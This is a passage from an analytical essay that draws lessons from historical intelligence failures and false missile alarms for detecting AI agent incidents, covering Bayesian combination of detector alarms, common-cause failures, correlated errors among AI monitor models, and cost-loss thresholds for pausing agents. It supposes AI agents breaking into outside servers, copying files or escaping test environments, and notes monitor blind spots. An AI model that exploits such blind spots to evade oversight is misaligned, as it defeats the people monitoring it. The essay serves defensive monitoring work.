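The Israeli army published the results of its investigation in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, followed in March. The army found that for years it had believed Hamas did not want a large war, and that it had prepared the border for much smaller raids. It had not treated Jericho Wall as a realistic plan. On the night before the attack, officers noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Hamas had done this before without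 attacking. At around four in the morning, about two and a half hours before the attack began, senior commanders discussed the signs and decided they did not justify an immediate full alert.

The signs therefore reached people who could act, and the failure was mostly in interpreting them, as in 1973. But both bodies were investigating themselves, which is a reason for caution. A panel of senior officers under the retired general Sami Turgeman later judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate. The Shin Bet also partly blamed government policy towards Gaza, a charge the prime minister's supporters rejected.

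### RYAN: a false alarm that fed itself

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, ordered a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what is known about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

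Moscow sent its officers lists of indicators to check. In London they had to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night, and look for changes in blood donation, including the price paid to donors, although British donors are not paid. Windows and cars were easier to observe, but their numbers could change for many innocent reasons, such as a late budget meeting.

According to Gordievsky, his colleagues did not believe that an attack was coming. They reported matches anyway because Moscow wanted them and ignoring its instructions was bad for their careers. Moscow then took the reports as evidence that its fears were justified and asked for more.

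Suppose officers check 50 indicators a week, and each has a 10% chance of showing something unusual in peacetime. They will find about five unusual results in an average peacetime week. If they report only those, Moscow will receive about 250 alarming reports a year and never hear of the roughly 2,350 checks that found nothing. Adding indicators makes this worse, since a list of 100 would produce twice as many alarming reports.

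Historians disagree about how dangerous this became. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces put some of their aircraft on alert. In 1984 American intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a board that advised the president on intelligence concluded instead that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the war scare is largely a myth. The evidence for a near disaster is thinner than popular accounts suggest, but Gordievsky's account of the reporting is worrying even if nobody in Moscow came close to ordering a launch.

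RYAN's officers passed their reports on promptly and their superiors were eager to receive them, the opposite of what happened before September 11. A faster channel or a more attentive leader would only have spread the error in those reports sooner.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

People who study intelligence failures already know how they ended, so they may be prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more likely after learning of it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them the outcome. They rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

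Hindsight makes Japan's request for reports on ships in Pearl Harbor look like an obvious clue. The former head of naval intelligence testified that Japan was also investigating naval installations at Seattle, Bremerton, Long Beach, San Diego, Panama and Manila. Its interest in the exact position of ships was unusual, but anyone who raised the alarm over every such inquiry would have been wrong about most of those places. After the war, Japanese officials did not list the harbour reports among the information that the attacking force had used.

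*Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes Roberta Wohlstetter's view that, before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, signals that later seemed unmistakable were "not merely ambiguous but occasionally inconsistent with such an attack".

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to count how often a sign appeared when nothing followed. Egypt held its exercises for years without invading, and Hamas had activated SIM cards before without attacking. These signs were therefore weaker evidence than they seem in a list compiled after the attacks. But even a weak sign can justify a precaution that takes little effort.

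A high accuracy rate can also mislead. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950 and supposedly boasted that he had denied every prediction of war and been wrong only twice. If he made one forecast a year, he was right in 46 of 48 years, or 96% of the time. But his two errors were the world wars, so his hit rate, the share of wars he predicted, was zero.

The opposite mistake is to count a warning as a false alarm when it led the enemy to call off the attack.

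### Are such failures inevitable?

Betts argues that intelligence failures are inevitable. In his view, the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and no method of analysis can make it certain. Leaders often hear correct estimates and reject them, and reorganising the intelligence services cannot prevent this. Reforms also weaken with time. Above all, the usual remedies are impractical or create new problems.

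Assuming the worst produces more false alarms, and Elazar had lost his influence because of a false alarm. Making officials argue both sides of a question can strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones, and leaders who are not experts then have to choose between experts. It also takes time that leaders don't have. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts could not read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

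Some remedies contradict each other. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on considered analysis. In October 1973, the mistake had been to disregard fresh signs because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. A rule to trust the analysts would have helped before the Cyprus crisis but done harm in 1973.

The strongest evidence for his view may be a comparison he makes in a footnote. After the 1973 war, the historian Avi Shlaim proposed several reforms of Israeli intelligence, including a central unit for evaluating reports and more independence for civilian agencies. The United States already had close equivalents but also failed to predict the war. Batchelder, in *Combating Surprise*, quotes the official American post-mortem, which described American analysis before the war as "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

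Centralising information also has drawbacks. After September 11, American reformers favoured centres that would bring together, or "fuse", intelligence from different agencies. Betts warned in his later book *Enemies of Intelligence* that such centres reduce competition between analysts and can become new places where information gets stuck, according to the CIA's review. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) reports that he favours small changes over radical ones.

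Lyman Kirkpatrick, who reviewed Wohlstetter's book for the CIA in the 1960s, was more hopeful. He accepted that nothing could provide certainty, but thought post-war reforms had largely removed the weaknesses she described. That looks too confident after September 11, but the reforms did fix some of the problems of 1941, when the army and navy had no system for producing a joint estimate.

The political scientist Amy Zegart puts more weight on organisation than Betts does. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she counted 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the September 11 plot, and argued that the agencies missed these chances because of their structures, cultures and incentives. Another political scientist, Erik Dahl, compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would attack, and Admiral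 Chester Nimitz believed them and set an ambush. Dahl thinks warnings succeed when they are specific and reach a leader who is willing to listen. But war had made Nimitz readier to listen than Kimmel could have been in peacetime, so the comparison does not show that better organisation alone would have saved Pearl Harbor.

These replies do not refute the claim that some failures are inevitable, but they show that some remedies can still work better than others, just as some brakes are better than others although none can prevent every collision. If a remedy halves the number of missed attacks but doubles the number of false alarms, whether to adopt it depends on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm each do.

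Ikani grades warnings from complete failure to full success in three respects: whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people took it seriously. She objects to simply sorting warnings into successes and failures. She calls the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a full success, even though the invasion went ahead, because analysts described the coming attack in detail and President Biden's administration accepted the warning.

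The same intelligence was much less persuasive in Paris and Berlin, so a single verdict on the warning would hide how differently governments received it. French and German officials remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons, some of which came from a fabricator known as Curveball, and the more recent surprise at the fall of Kabul. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when Russia invaded and had to leave by road.

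Her approach also helps identify what to fix. On her scale, September 11 scores badly for communication, and October 2023 for analysis. A new channel between agencies would address the first problem but do little about the second. Adding the grades together would be misleading, because RYAN would score well for communication and for the attention of leaders, both of which made its bad analysis more dangerous.

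### What to build, and what it costs

The cases support several requirements for an early-warning system. Betts is right that each has a cost, so the table includes one.

| Requirement | Case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let one named team see every signal about a given danger | Pearl Harbor, September 11 | More people can leak secrets, and the team's mistakes reach everyone |
| Record where each report originally came from and whether each sensor is working | Israel, 1973 | More paperwork, and a risk of exposing sources |
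| Write down what would disprove the current theory, and look for it on fixed dates | Israel, 1973 and 2023 | Analysts' time, and the review may become a ritual |
| Report the checks that found nothing as well as the matches | RYAN | Many more results to store and summarise |
| Plan for the shortest warning that is likely, and prepare slow measures in advance | Pearl Harbor, Israel in 1973 | Expensive readiness that may never be needed |
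| Have recipients reply with what they will do, and check the reply | Pearl Harbor | Time, when people are busiest |

The review of the current theory is the easiest part to do badly. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) notes that analysts face pressure to agree on a clean story, and may keep quiet for fear of raising a false alarm or annoying their superiors. It recommends a premortem, in which analysts assume that their conclusion was wrong and work out how that could have happened. For example, analysts at an AI company who believe that a model cannot get out of its test environment might assume that it did and ask how. If they decide that the most likely route is a misconfigured network connection, someone can check that connection.

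### Where AI is different

Intelligence services have decades of wars and coups to study, but AI has had few severe incidents, so nobody can check a list of indicators against a long record. Even the military record is skewed towards failures because, as Ikani points out, intelligence successes are less visible and often stay secret. We therefore cannot use the famous failures to estimate how often warnings fail, but they are more useful for finding ways a system can break.

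AI also changes faster than most armies. The Concept became outdated when Egypt changed its plan, and Israel had about a year to notice. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyberattack abilities double every four months, which means they grow eightfold in a year. At that rate, a yearly review of what models cannot do would be out of date for most of the year.

The most important difference may be who holds the evidence. Israel had to spy on Egypt, but an AI developer can read its own agents' logs and run tests on its own models. This should make warning easier, especially since most developers don't want to cause an attack. But they have commercial reasons to play down a danger, and outsiders depend on what they choose to share. Egypt's announcement that it was releasing 20,000 reservists helped reassure Israeli analysts. An outside evaluator who receives only a developer's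 summary of its logs has a similar problem, even if every statement in the summary is true.

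## How independent signals are combined

An outside evaluator who has only a developer's summary of its logs could ask for a second kind of evidence, such as a record of the network traffic leaving the developer's test machines. How much this adds depends on the second signal's accuracy and the rarity of the danger. The calculation is simple if the two signals err independently, but it gives far too much confidence if one fault can make both wrong.

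### Bayes's rule and the base rate

Suppose an AI company runs three detectors for agents that break into outside systems. One is a model that reads the agents' transcripts, another watches network traffic, and the third looks for stolen passwords in the agents' files. A break-in is under way in 1 of every 1,000 weeks. Each detector has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

When the transcript detector fires in a given week, a break-in is still unlikely, even though the detector is right far more often than it is wrong. In a million weeks, 1,000 would have a break-in, and the detector would fire in 800 of them. It would also fire in 5% of the 999,000 harmless weeks, or 49,950. Only 800 of the 50,750 alarms, about 1.6%, would be real. The frequency of the danger before anyone looks at the evidence is called the base rate. As in the tornado example, most alarms are false because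 the base rate is low.

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer with less counting. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the observation is if the danger is real than if it is not. For an alarm from one of these detectors, it is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. The odds of a break-in start at 1 to 999, so one alarm raises them to 16 to 999. The corresponding probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, 16 ÷ 1,015, or about 1.6%. If a second detector fires and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds rise by another factor of 16.

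| Alarms | Odds of a break-in | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 16 to 999 | 1.6% |
| Two | 256 to 999 | 20% |
| Three | 4,096 to 999 | 80% |

A single detector with the same hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 week in 5,000 to be as convincing as all three together. Building three ordinary detectors may well be easier than building one that good.

The table counts only detectors that the company checked and found firing. A detector that has not fired is also evidence. It stays off in 20% of weeks with a break-in and 95% of weeks without one, so its likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. If two detectors fire and the third does not, the probability of a break-in is about 5%, down from 20% when the third is unchecked. If only one of the three fires, the probability is 0.07%, slightly lower than before anyone checked the detectors. An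 analyst who reports the one alarm but not the two detectors that stayed off makes the same mistake as the KGB officers in RYAN, who reported only their matches.

A capability warning raises the starting odds. Suppose testers find that the company's new model is much better at breaking into servers, and the company now expects a break-in in 1 week in 100. The probability of a break-in is then 14% after one alarm instead of 1.6%, and 72% after two instead of 20%. The company therefore has good reason to respond to alarms sooner, even though the detectors haven't changed.

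The three detectors are independent here if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from another more likely in weeks without a break-in, and a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely in weeks with a break-in. They should still often agree, because all of them tend to fire when there is a break-in.

### Voting rules

Many organisations prefer counting alarms to multiplying odds. They might act if at least one of three detectors fires, if at least two do, or only if all three do. The comparison of these rules below assumes that the detectors' errors are independent.

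| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 5% | 2.6 | 1.6% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 11% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | Under 0.01 | 80% |

The any-one rule misses a break-in only if all three detectors miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the weeks with a break-in. But all three stay off in only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, of harmless weeks, so the rule raises a false alarm in the other 14.3%.

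On these numbers, the two-of-three rule is the most attractive because it catches more break-ins than a single detector and produces about a seventh as many false alarms. Usually, improving one of these makes the other worse. A company might still prefer another rule, depending on how much harm a missed break-in and a false alarm each cause and how long a second alarm takes to arrive.

Counting alarms also discards information. The two-of-three rule treats two alarms and three alarms alike, although the probability of an incident is 5% when two detectors raise an alarm and the third is silent, and 80% when all three raise one. The rule also counts a poor detector's alarm as much as a good one's, whereas Bayes's rule weights each detector by its likelihood ratio.

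### One fault, three alarms

Now suppose all three detectors get their data from one logging service, and a fault in this service sets off all of them in 1% of harmless weeks. Each detector's total false-alarm rate is still 5%, so engineers who test them one at a time will notice nothing wrong.

In 100,000 weeks, 100 would have a break-in, and all three detectors would fire in about 51 of those. The fault would set off all three in another 999 weeks, and all three would fire by chance in about 7 more. A break-in would therefore account for 51 of the 1,057 weeks with three alarms, or about 5%, compared with the 80% calculated for independent detectors.

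When a logging fault can set off all three detectors at once, two alarms are stronger evidence of a break-in than three. If only two detectors fire, the fault cannot be the cause, and the probability of a break-in is about 8%.

Adding more detectors that use the same service hardly helps. The fault sets all of them off in 1% of harmless weeks, however many there are, so the likelihood ratio for a unanimous alarm can never exceed 100, or the probability about 9%. Adding one detector of the same quality that does not use the service helps far more. If it fires along with the other three, the probability rises from 5% to 45%.

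The logging fault is an example of common-cause failure. Israel ran the same risk in 1973 by relying so heavily on Marwan. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that this kind of failure can cancel the benefit of having spares. They trace the first guidance on modelling it to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

The simplest model of shared failures is the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The engineer splits each component's failure rate into failures that happen independently and failures caused by events that disable the whole group. Beta is the fraction of the total rate that comes from these group-wide events. In the example, the shared fault accounts for 1 percentage point of each detector's 5% false-alarm rate, so beta is 20%.

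Misses can have a common cause too. If 20% of each detector's misses came from a shared fault, all three would miss a break-in 4.4% of the time instead of 0.8%. Under the any-one rule, the company would miss more than five times as many break-ins as it expected.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault always affects every component, when a real one might affect two out of three. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* also covers models in which a shock disables a random number of components. An AI company with few past incidents can only guess at beta anyway. But leaving beta out amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is hard to defend when the same team installed all three detectors on the same servers.

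### The false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States built its missile warning system around two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and minutes later radars on the ground track the missile. Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this principle "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate. Either kind of sensor can be wrong, but seldom for the same reason. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon, which would not have triggered a heat sensor.

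False indications were routine. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been a threat to North America, and no attack followed. Four incidents in that period went to the next level, which brought in senior commanders. In two of these, the sensors had detected something real, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two came from the warning system's computers.

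On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, which says that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Simulated attack data had got into the live system. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that officers had checked the raw satellite and radar data and found no sign of an attack.

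The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, continuously sent the other command posts test messages that included a space for the number of missiles detected. The number was normally zero, but the chip replaced some zeros with 2s at random. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, according to Hart and Goldwater, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were getting different numbers.

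The false alarm recurred three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, traces those two alarms and a six-second one on 28 May to the same chip. Because the three alarms in ten days had a common source, they were not independent evidence of an attack.

In both years the satellites and radars worked, and the fault was in the equipment that processed or passed on their data. Using sensors that rely on different physics doesn't protect against a fault in a computer that handles all their results. The officers could get around the fault in 1980 because the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to each command post. Before June, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most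 conditions, the officer had to compare the direct data with NORAD's version.

Using two types of sensor does not rule out coincidence either. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that these false alerts could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test. The radars and satellites would then have detected a real launch.

### Petrov's judgment in 1983

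The Soviet officer who faced a false alarm on 26 September 1983 had less to check it against. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm during a rare alignment of the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar could not have detected real missiles until minutes later, so at first the lack of a radar signal was only weak evidence of a false alarm.

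Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes's rule well. He had been told that an American attack would be massive, so a report of five missiles was unlikely in a real attack and much more likely to result from a fault in the new system. The report's likelihood ratio may even have been below 1, which would make war less probable than before the alarm.

But he relied on a theory of how the enemy would behave, as Israeli intelligence did in 1973, and his happened to be a good one. Forden points out that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched its own by mistake. It apparently put up more satellites later, in a different orbit, to watch the American missile fields from a second angle. The sun could not dazzle both sets at once, so the new satellites did not need to work on a different physical principle.

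### Curveball: a hundred reports from one man

Curveball, the fabricator whom French and German officials remembered in 2022, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his statements, although the Americans had no direct access to him and the agency did not try to check whether he was reliable.

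In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed their view of the mobile factories to several sources. Besides Curveball, three other sources had each supplied one report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator, but analysts used his report anyway because nobody had withdrawn it. Another of the three took back his story a year later. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of mobile weapons factories and concluded that two suspicious trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

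Treating reports as independent when they are not can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose each of a hundred reports is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the reports are assumed to be independent, their ratios multiply to about 13,800, which by Bayes's rule turns odds of 1 to 999 into a probability of 93%. But if all hundred are true or false depending on whether one man is honest, the last ninety-nine add almost nothing to the first.

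Analysts looked for corroboration and found that some of the places Curveball described were where he said they were. A CIA officer objected that this showed only that he had been there. The officer was right, because a liar who had worked at a site would also describe it correctly. Confirming such a detail therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Analysts also gave little weight to evidence against him. When satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that the mobile factories supposedly used, they speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. The idea was not absurd, since Iraq had a history of deception. But the photographs were little use as a test of his story if analysts would count a clear path as support and explain away a blocked one.

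The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that the commission investigating the affair also found that Curveball influenced assessments even on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge. One source can therefore affect signals that do not cite him, because the analysts who produce them have read his reports.

### A test of independence

To find faults that might mislead two signals at once, it helps to ask what the signals have in common, and then what would happen if the common part were wrong. This is easier than trying to list every such fault, which nobody can do.

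| Shared | Question | How one fault could mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do both depend on the same log, document or test set? | A gap in the log hides the danger from every reader |
| Model | Does the same AI model, or a close relative, make both judgments? | Both overlook the same disguise |
| Vendor | Does one supplier's software or network carry both? | A bad update stops both, or sets both off |
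| Funder | Does one organisation pay for both and gain from a particular answer? | Both play down a danger that would delay a product |
| Staff | Did the same people build, adjust or check both? | One engineer's misunderstanding gets into both |
| Theory | Do both assume the same account of how the harm would happen? | Neither covers a route that the theory rules out |

Every "yes" should lead to an estimate of how often that fault would affect both signals. If nobody can make that estimate, the cautious choice is to count the two as a single signal when both indicate danger or both indicate no danger.

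A second signal can still be useful if it shares some sources of error with the first, but the two will fail together more often than independent signals would. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and often made the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. When 48 of the resulting programs were run on a million test inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification that all the agents had to follow.

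Ron and colleagues then had the programs vote in threes. The average number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But if the errors had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

Testers can also measure shared errors directly by giving the signals cases with known answers. Suppose a company plants 1,000 fake break-ins and each of two monitors misses 100 of them. If their errors were independent, about 10 break-ins would get past both. If 60 get past both, the second monitor is catching only 40 of the 100 that the first missed. However, this method reveals only the faults that testers think to plant.

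### A second AI model as monitor

A company may have a second AI model read its agents' transcripts, and perhaps a third from another developer. These monitors usually do not provide signals from independent data, because they read the same transcript. If an agent did something that the transcript does not record, adding more monitors will not help detect it.

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) consider groups of AI reviewers that must approve an action, and look for the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve it wrongly. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three of them rely on the same out-of-date data, that number is one. Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals cannot raise it. He and Yu also show that three copies of one model reading separate sources can be safer against bad data than three different models reading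 one source, though a flaw in the model would affect all three copies.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent signals, because the models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

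Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The correlation between judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related and found a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

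Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

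The evidence is mixed on whether combining models from different developers makes their errors more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference for the most advanced models, with correlations of 0.40 between Google models and 0.42 between models from different companies. Mixing strong and weak models helped more in their tests, with an error correlation of only 0.07. But the weak models were often wrong, and on general questions a vote among the three strong models was more accurate than a vote of the mixed group (93.3% vs. 91.5%). The mixed group was more accurate on a dataset about harmful answers (71.3% vs. 68.0%).

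All these judges were rating text, not watching an agent try to hide a break-in, so the exact figures may not carry over to monitoring. Still, a monitor may be lenient towards an agent that resembles it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

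The missile warning system suggests that a program checking network traffic for connections to unknown servers would be a better second monitor than another reader of the transcript. The program would not share the transcript's gaps or a language model's blind spots. It would miss other things, since an agent can do harm through a connection that looks ordinary, but it and a transcript reader are less likely to miss the same break-in than two transcript readers are.

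### Several benchmarks of one skill

Scores on programming and mathematics tests tend to rise together, so if a new model sets records on five of them in the same week, an analyst does not have five independent signs of a general leap in ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares 19 models on five well-known benchmarks and finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models.

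The five benchmarks may still agree because they all measure a real ability, in which case the analyst's conclusion is right and four of the tests were unnecessary. To test whether the benchmarks are independent, the analyst can look for causes that would make all five wrong together. The model may have seen the questions in training (data), the developer may have run and reported every test (funder and staff), or success on short, tidy exercises may be weak evidence that the model could carry out a long attack on a defended network (theory). A sixth benchmark of the same sort would not rule out any of these possibilities, but a test by an outside team, using an unpublished task on a realistic network, would rule out most of them.

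Asking several AI models to forecast the next advance has a similar weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones by Kohli's formula.

### Many news stories about one leak

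Forty news reports that an AI company has lost control of an agent count as one signal if they all describe the same leaked memo. The reports are not independent, even though the outlets have different owners and reporters, because they rely on the same data. The number of articles mostly measures interest in the memo.

The false alarm of November 1979 shows how long such an error can last. The Washington Post and The New York Times both covered it, and press accounts based on Pentagon briefings blamed a NORAD employee for loading a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test the computers, and its output had "inexplicably" reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly what had happened. Yet Gates's memoir and Forden's history both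 repeat the story of the tape, so a reader who compared them with the newspapers would find that they all agreed.

To count the signals in a case like this, an analyst can check each story for a witness or document that appears in no other. Thirty-eight of the forty stories might rely only on the memo, while one quotes an engineer who saw the agent's logs and another has a statement from the owner of a server the agent had entered. That would make at most three signals, or two if the engineer also leaked the memo.

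## When to raise the alarm

Once an analyst has counted the separate signals, someone has to decide whether they justify acting. A lower alert threshold catches more dangers, and catches them sooner, but produces more false alarms. Waiting for another week of data can reduce both misses and false alarms, but leaves less time to respond. The right threshold depends on how burdensome the action is and how much harm it would prevent.

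### The cost-loss rule

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies a standard rule from weather forecasting to Aesop's fable. When the shepherd boy cries wolf and six villagers respond, each loses an hour's work worth $10, so responding costs $60. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, it kills three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600.

If the probability of a wolf is *p*, staying at home costs the villagers *p* × $600 on average, and running up the hill costs $60 whether or not they find a wolf. They should run if *p* × $600 is more than $60, that is, if *p* is above 10%.

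In general, if acting costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L*, the average cost of doing nothing is *pL*. Acting is cheaper when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

*L* has to include only the harm that the action would prevent, since few actions prevent all of it. *L* also shrinks with time. For example, stopping an agent that has already copied half of a company's files can protect only the other half.

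Villagers who follow this rule will make many wasted trips. If the probability of a wolf is 20% each time, they will find no wolf on four trips in five. But five trips cost $300 and save an average of $600 worth of sheep, so the trips are still worth making.

### Cheap steps and drastic ones

In the earlier example with three break-in detectors, the probability of a break-in was 1.6% after one alarm, 20% after two and 80% after three. One alarm therefore justifies only a step that costs less than 1.6% of the loss it would avert. Suppose the company can take three steps, each in addition to the one before.

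| Step | Extra cost (*C*) | Extra loss averted (*L*) | Threshold (*C* ÷ *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an engineer read the agents' logs | $500 | $1 million | 0.05% |
| Pause the suspect agent for a day | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |
| Disconnect every agent for a week | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |

A break-in is under way in 0.1% of weeks, so reading the logs is worthwhile every week, even without an alarm. One alarm justifies pausing the suspect agent, unless the company has checked the other two detectors and found them silent, because their silence lowers the probability of a break-in to 0.07%. Disconnecting every agent is justified only after three alarms. If a capability warning has raised the expected frequency of break-ins to 1 week in 100, two alarms are enough, because the probability of a break-in is then 72%.

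Cheap steps can also give the company better evidence for the expensive decision, an advantage the table leaves out. For example, an engineer who reads the logs may find out whether the alarm is real. But if the check takes a day and the agent would finish its work in that time, disconnecting the agents afterwards might avert only $1 million in losses, half of what disconnecting them costs. By then the company could not justify disconnecting them even if it were certain of the break-in.

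The threshold for pausing an agent also depends on whose losses the company counts. The company pays for a pause, but if the agent breaks into someone else's server, the server's owner suffers most of the harm. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the loss and ignores the rest will set the threshold at 10% instead of 1%. It will then leave the agent running after one alarm, even if it judges the evidence correctly.

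The rule minimises the average loss, which may not be the right aim for someone whom one very bad month could ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. A false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but limiting extreme losses justifies a rate of 23%. With the forecasting system in his example, the higher rate raises the hit rate from about 47% to 75%. A waterworks that could pay for one ruined pump but not three has a good reason to accept the extra false alarms.

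The rule requires estimates of *C*, *L* and *p*, which may be little better than guesses for a severe AI incident. It is still useful when the estimated probability is far from the threshold. If a step costs a thousandth of the loss it would avert, two experts who put the probability at 1% and 10% can both support it without settling their disagreement.

### Adding up weak signs

Some dangers appear as a rise in small events, none of which is alarming by itself. Suppose an AI company counts near misses, such as an agent trying to access a server it has no permission to use. The company normally averages 2 a week, and its engineers think an average of 4 would mean something was seriously wrong. A single week with 4 or more is weak evidence of a problem, since about one normal week in seven has that many.

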